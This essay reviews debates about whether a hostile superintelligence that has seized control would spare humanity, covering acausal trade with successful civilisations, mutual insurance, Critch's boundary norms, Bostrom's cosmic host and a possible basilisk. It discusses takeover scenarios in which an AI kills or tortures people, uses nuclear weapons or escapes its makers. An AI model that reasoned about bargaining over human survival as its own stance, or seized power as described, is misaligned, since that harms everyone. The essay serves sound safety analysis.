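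*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect an AI to leave Earth alone. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output if it left a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily spare the money, but he won't send it without a reason. People also couldn't count on trading their work for the sunlight, because the AI could probably produce more with it than they could.

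Payment from successful civilisations would give the AI a reason. Let f be the share of its resources that a hostile AI gives up by sparing people, w the share of worlds in which people succeed, and t the share of their resources that successful civilisations pay out. Suppose each side controls the same amount in its own world, and the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity. Sparing people is worthwhile for it when:

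wt > (1 − w)f

If people succeed in one world in ten and the AI gives up only Earth's sunlight, t must exceed about four parts in a billion.

But an AI that spread to other galaxies would lose more from a delay than from giving up one planet's sunlight. Sparing people could delay it, because the quickest way to start spreading might be to cover Earth in factories, leaving it uninhabitable. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that the expansion of the universe puts about three more galaxies beyond reach every year, or one part in five billion of all those still reachable. If alien civilisations are also expanding, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay could lose the AI as much as one part in 100 million.

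The table shows how much successful civilisations would have to give up, in parts per billion of everything they own. The middle column assumes an AI that never leaves the solar system, and the last column assumes one that spreads as far as it can.

| Worlds in which people succeed | Payment if the AI gives up only Earth's sunlight | Payment if it loses a year at one part in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
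| 1 in 2 | 0.45 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.1 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 45 | 990 |
| 1 in a million | 450,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 450 million | More than they own |

Matolcsi thinks enough people care about their families and friends to raise about one part in ten million. That would compensate for a year's delay if people succeed in at least one world in eleven.

These figures leave out the danger that people pose to the AI. While people are alive and free, they might fight back or build a rival, and an AI that spared them too early could lose its chance at the whole universe. Greenblatt thinks a trade offer could persuade an AI to spare people once it was in control, but that it would take a far larger offer to change how it seized power. Matolcsi agrees that the promise of a few planets wouldn't stop an AI from using nuclear weapons to destroy a country if that made its victory more likely.

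### Would anyone pay?

Successful civilisations might have better uses for their planets than rescuing people in failed worlds. Soares guessed that one large universe of happy people would be more than twice as good as two small ones, which would make such rescues a waste. Matolcsi answered that only people who judge outcomes by total happiness have to accept this, and that everyone else could use their own share of resources for the rescue. He also found it strange to warn parents that AI would kill their children while refusing to use a billionth of humanity's future resources to save them.

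They would also have to keep their side of the deal after they had survived, like the hitchhiker who has to pay once she has reached town. Matolcsi worried that in a million years his future self would think the planets were better used for something else, so he wanted to bind himself now. One reader compared this to a child's vow to spend any fortune he makes on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought that a rich adult might well keep such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. Other readers warned him against firm commitments while acausal bargaining was so poorly understood. He settled for promising to support the scheme unless a serious new objection appeared.

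Soares's more damaging objection was that success might be extremely rare among the worlds most like ours. Someone who doesn't know whether the billionth digit of pi is even gives it a probability of 50%, but the digit is the same in every world. Likewise, people might reasonably think they have an even chance of building safe AI when the difficulty of the problem and their own abilities have already settled the outcome in almost all of those worlds. If turning failure into success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, only one branch of reality in 38 billion trillion succeeds. Everything the people in that branch had would hardly be enough to trade for a single star for people in the other branches.

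Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought this was hard to reconcile with Soares's decision to work on AI safety. Suppose his being alive reduces the risk of disaster by one in ten billion. A little luck around the time of his conception decided whether he or someone else was born, so that luck alone changed the share of successful worlds by far more than one in 38 billion trillion. The argument is good, but it gives only limited support to their case for trade. Greenblatt admitted that a success rate of one in ten billion would make trade difficult, and by the formula above a year's delay would then require 100 times everything the successful civilisations owned.

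Soares accepted that 75 lucky tosses might well be enough if they began 50 years ago, since tosses that early would change who was born. But people in worlds that split from ours so long ago would have less reason to care about us in particular, and they would have many more failed worlds to choose from.

Humans in the successful worlds would also have to decide which AIs to compensate, without knowing whether a hostile AI might want paperclips, giant gold obelisks or something else. Matolcsi answered that they could pick at random. If there are a million equally likely kinds of hostile AI, each kind takes over in a millionth of the failed worlds and receives resources from a millionth of the successful ones, so the bargain is as good for each as if there were only one kind. Soares doubted that anyone could sample so accurately, since most of the AIs they imagined might never exist anywhere.

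Soares withdrew this objection after Matolcsi proposed a bet and they began drafting statements for the judges. He conceded that a successful civilisation could wait until some alien species within its reach was about to build a hostile AI, and use that AI as its sample. But he pointed out that the civilisation would then not need a simulation. It could approach the AI openly and buy the species the AI had conquered in exchange for a star. He therefore thought a hostile AI might keep people, or records of their minds, to sell to whatever aliens it met. Some buyers would be kind, but others might have strange uses for them.

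### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt suggested that civilisations could insure one another even if they had nothing else in common. For example, three planets might each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. If they all resolve to spend a thousandth of their future resources on rescuing the others, everyone survives unless all three lose control, and each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%.

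Soares replied that civilisations able to judge their own competence wouldn't join an insurance pool with people like us, just as nobody would share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a throat tumour. Greenblatt answered that the smoker should have joined at age ten, when nobody knew who would smoke, and that an updateless civilisation would honour the agreement it would have wanted at that stage. Soares suspected that competent civilisations would find better deals and would distrust a contract that people could accept only by not thinking too hard about it.

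Insurance also fails if everyone makes the same mistake. If the three planets succeed or fail together, the chance of survival stays at 50% whatever they promise. The title of a May 2025 LessWrong post raises the question of whether civilisations that can rescue one another should therefore randomise. If they chose different ways of building AI, their failures would be less likely to coincide, though some would have to take an approach they thought was worse.

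By the end, Soares and his critics agreed that no clever trick would make a hostile AI spare people. Somebody would have to offer it resources in return, and it wouldn't give up anything close to the half of the universe in Soares's example of an AI released by its captors. They also agreed that those resources would have to come from worlds where people succeed in building safe AI, so the prospect of a rescue is no substitute for building it. Matolcsi nevertheless considered the argument a strong reason not to put the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80%, while Soares still recommended that people expect "oblivion".

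### Norms instead of deals

Critch, who proved that programs can cooperate using bounded proofs, thinks this debate gives too much weight to individual deals. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he argues that a civilisation would do better to work out what distant agents value in general, because many of them might then reward it. Those agents could also share norms, which may include refusing certain kinds of trade.

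Civilisations could agree on norms by reasoning, without simulating one another. Critch illustrates this with a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that every civilisation upholds some norm. Suppose each civilisation will uphold the norm if it can prove the conditional "if x is provable, then x is true". A proof of x would also prove this conditional. So if x is provable, every civilisation can prove the conditional and will uphold the norm, which makes x true. This reasoning is itself a proof of the conditional, so every civilisation upholds the norm.

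Critch thinks the most likely norms are about respecting boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, by getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing. "Ask before you enter my home" seems to matter more than "copy this season's fashions", and he thinks this is because only the first protects a boundary. The same principle implies that aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. A hostile AI that accepted such norms might leave people alone without anyone offering it something in return for sparing them individually. But Critch strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't discover and obey the norms automatically, and he doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

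A reviewer on LessWrong agreed that distant agents would rely more on reasoning than on literal simulation, but doubted most of the rest of the argument. The reviewer argued that human moral philosophy reflects human biases and life on Earth, while norms shared across the universe might depend on facts nobody here knows and could seem as strange to us as a hatred of logarithmic spirals. The reviewer also found little mathematical support for the idea that boundaries would be central, and didn't expect proofs like Payor's to extend far beyond simple games.

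Even a norm of kindness to others might not protect people. The less an agent fears what stronger agents will do to it, the less selfish reason it has to follow such a norm. The norm might also apply only to civilisations more advanced than ours. And if it protects only those who follow it, people may already have disqualified themselves by how they treat animals.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, approaches the same question by considering a "cosmic host", the entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of civilisations that span galaxies, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists because there are several independent ways it could. For example, an infinite universe would almost certainly contain very advanced civilisations.

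The host can influence agents it can't reach. If they care about something in a region the host controls, it can treat that thing well or badly depending on how it predicts they will behave. Bostrom argues that we have prudential reasons to follow the host's norms, because what happens to us might depend on it, and perhaps moral reasons too. Similarly, a passenger who shares a sleeping compartment with several people who want the window open should probably leave it open, even if he is strong enough to get his way. Bostrom therefore wants people to build AI that respects the host's norms and is modest about its own claims.

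A hostile AI might follow the same advice out of self-interest, and it would be much better than people at working out the norms. Whether those norms would lead it to spare anyone depends on who belongs to the host. Bostrom suggests that the host might prefer newcomers whose goals are easily satisfied. Human values seem easy to satisfy, since most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. But the host might consist mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control, and such AIs might all tend to end up with the same goal. The host would then have reason to welcome another such AI, but Bostrom identifies no reason for it to protect that AI's makers.

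### Could the same reasoning favour punishment?

A hostile AI that doesn't care about people has no preference of its own between sparing them and tormenting them. If one group of distant agents offers it 10 planets to leave people in peace and another offers 11 to make them suffer, it accepts the second offer.

Bostrom's host might even have the motive that Roko attributed to a future AI. Bostrom thinks the host may want people to build a superintelligence, which could do what the host wants in this part of the universe better than people can. He tentatively infers that the host would dislike delays that make it more likely that superintelligence is never built. A six-month pause by a leading company to check its safety measures would be a minor concern, because competitors would soon catch up, but a worldwide moratorium might become a permanent ban. Bostrom doesn't suggest that the host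 would punish people for supporting a moratorium, but someone could construct a new basilisk by adding that claim.

That basilisk has the same main weakness as the earlier one, but worse. The host would gain from having people punished only if those people could foresee it, and they know even less about the host than about an AI trained on human writing. Mercy doesn't require them to foresee anything. In Matolcsi's scheme, the hostile AI and the successful civilisation predict each other, and the people whose lives depend on the deal need never have heard of it. So human ignorance is a good reason to doubt that distant agents would trade to have people punished as a deterrent, but it gives no reason to doubt that they would trade for mercy.

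Distant agents might still want people to suffer because they thought people deserved it, whether or not anyone foresaw this. One of Matolcsi's readers argued that if an AI should be kind to humans in case humans' descendants are simulating it, then humans should be kind to crows in case their own simulators descend from crows. Matolcsi agreed that this was some extra reason to treat animals well. But he thought it much weaker than the AI's reason to spare people, because crows have never feared losing a war with primates and resolved to reward primates that showed mercy.

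Critch thinks it is a mistake to dwell on the worst trades that distant agents might make. He argues in *Acausal normalcy* that most species want to go on existing, so they are unlikely to agree on rules that forbid a species to protect itself. If he is right, people who delay AI to survive have little to fear. Even if he is wrong, they can't tell whether the host would object more to delay or to haste, which Bostrom himself finds very unclear.
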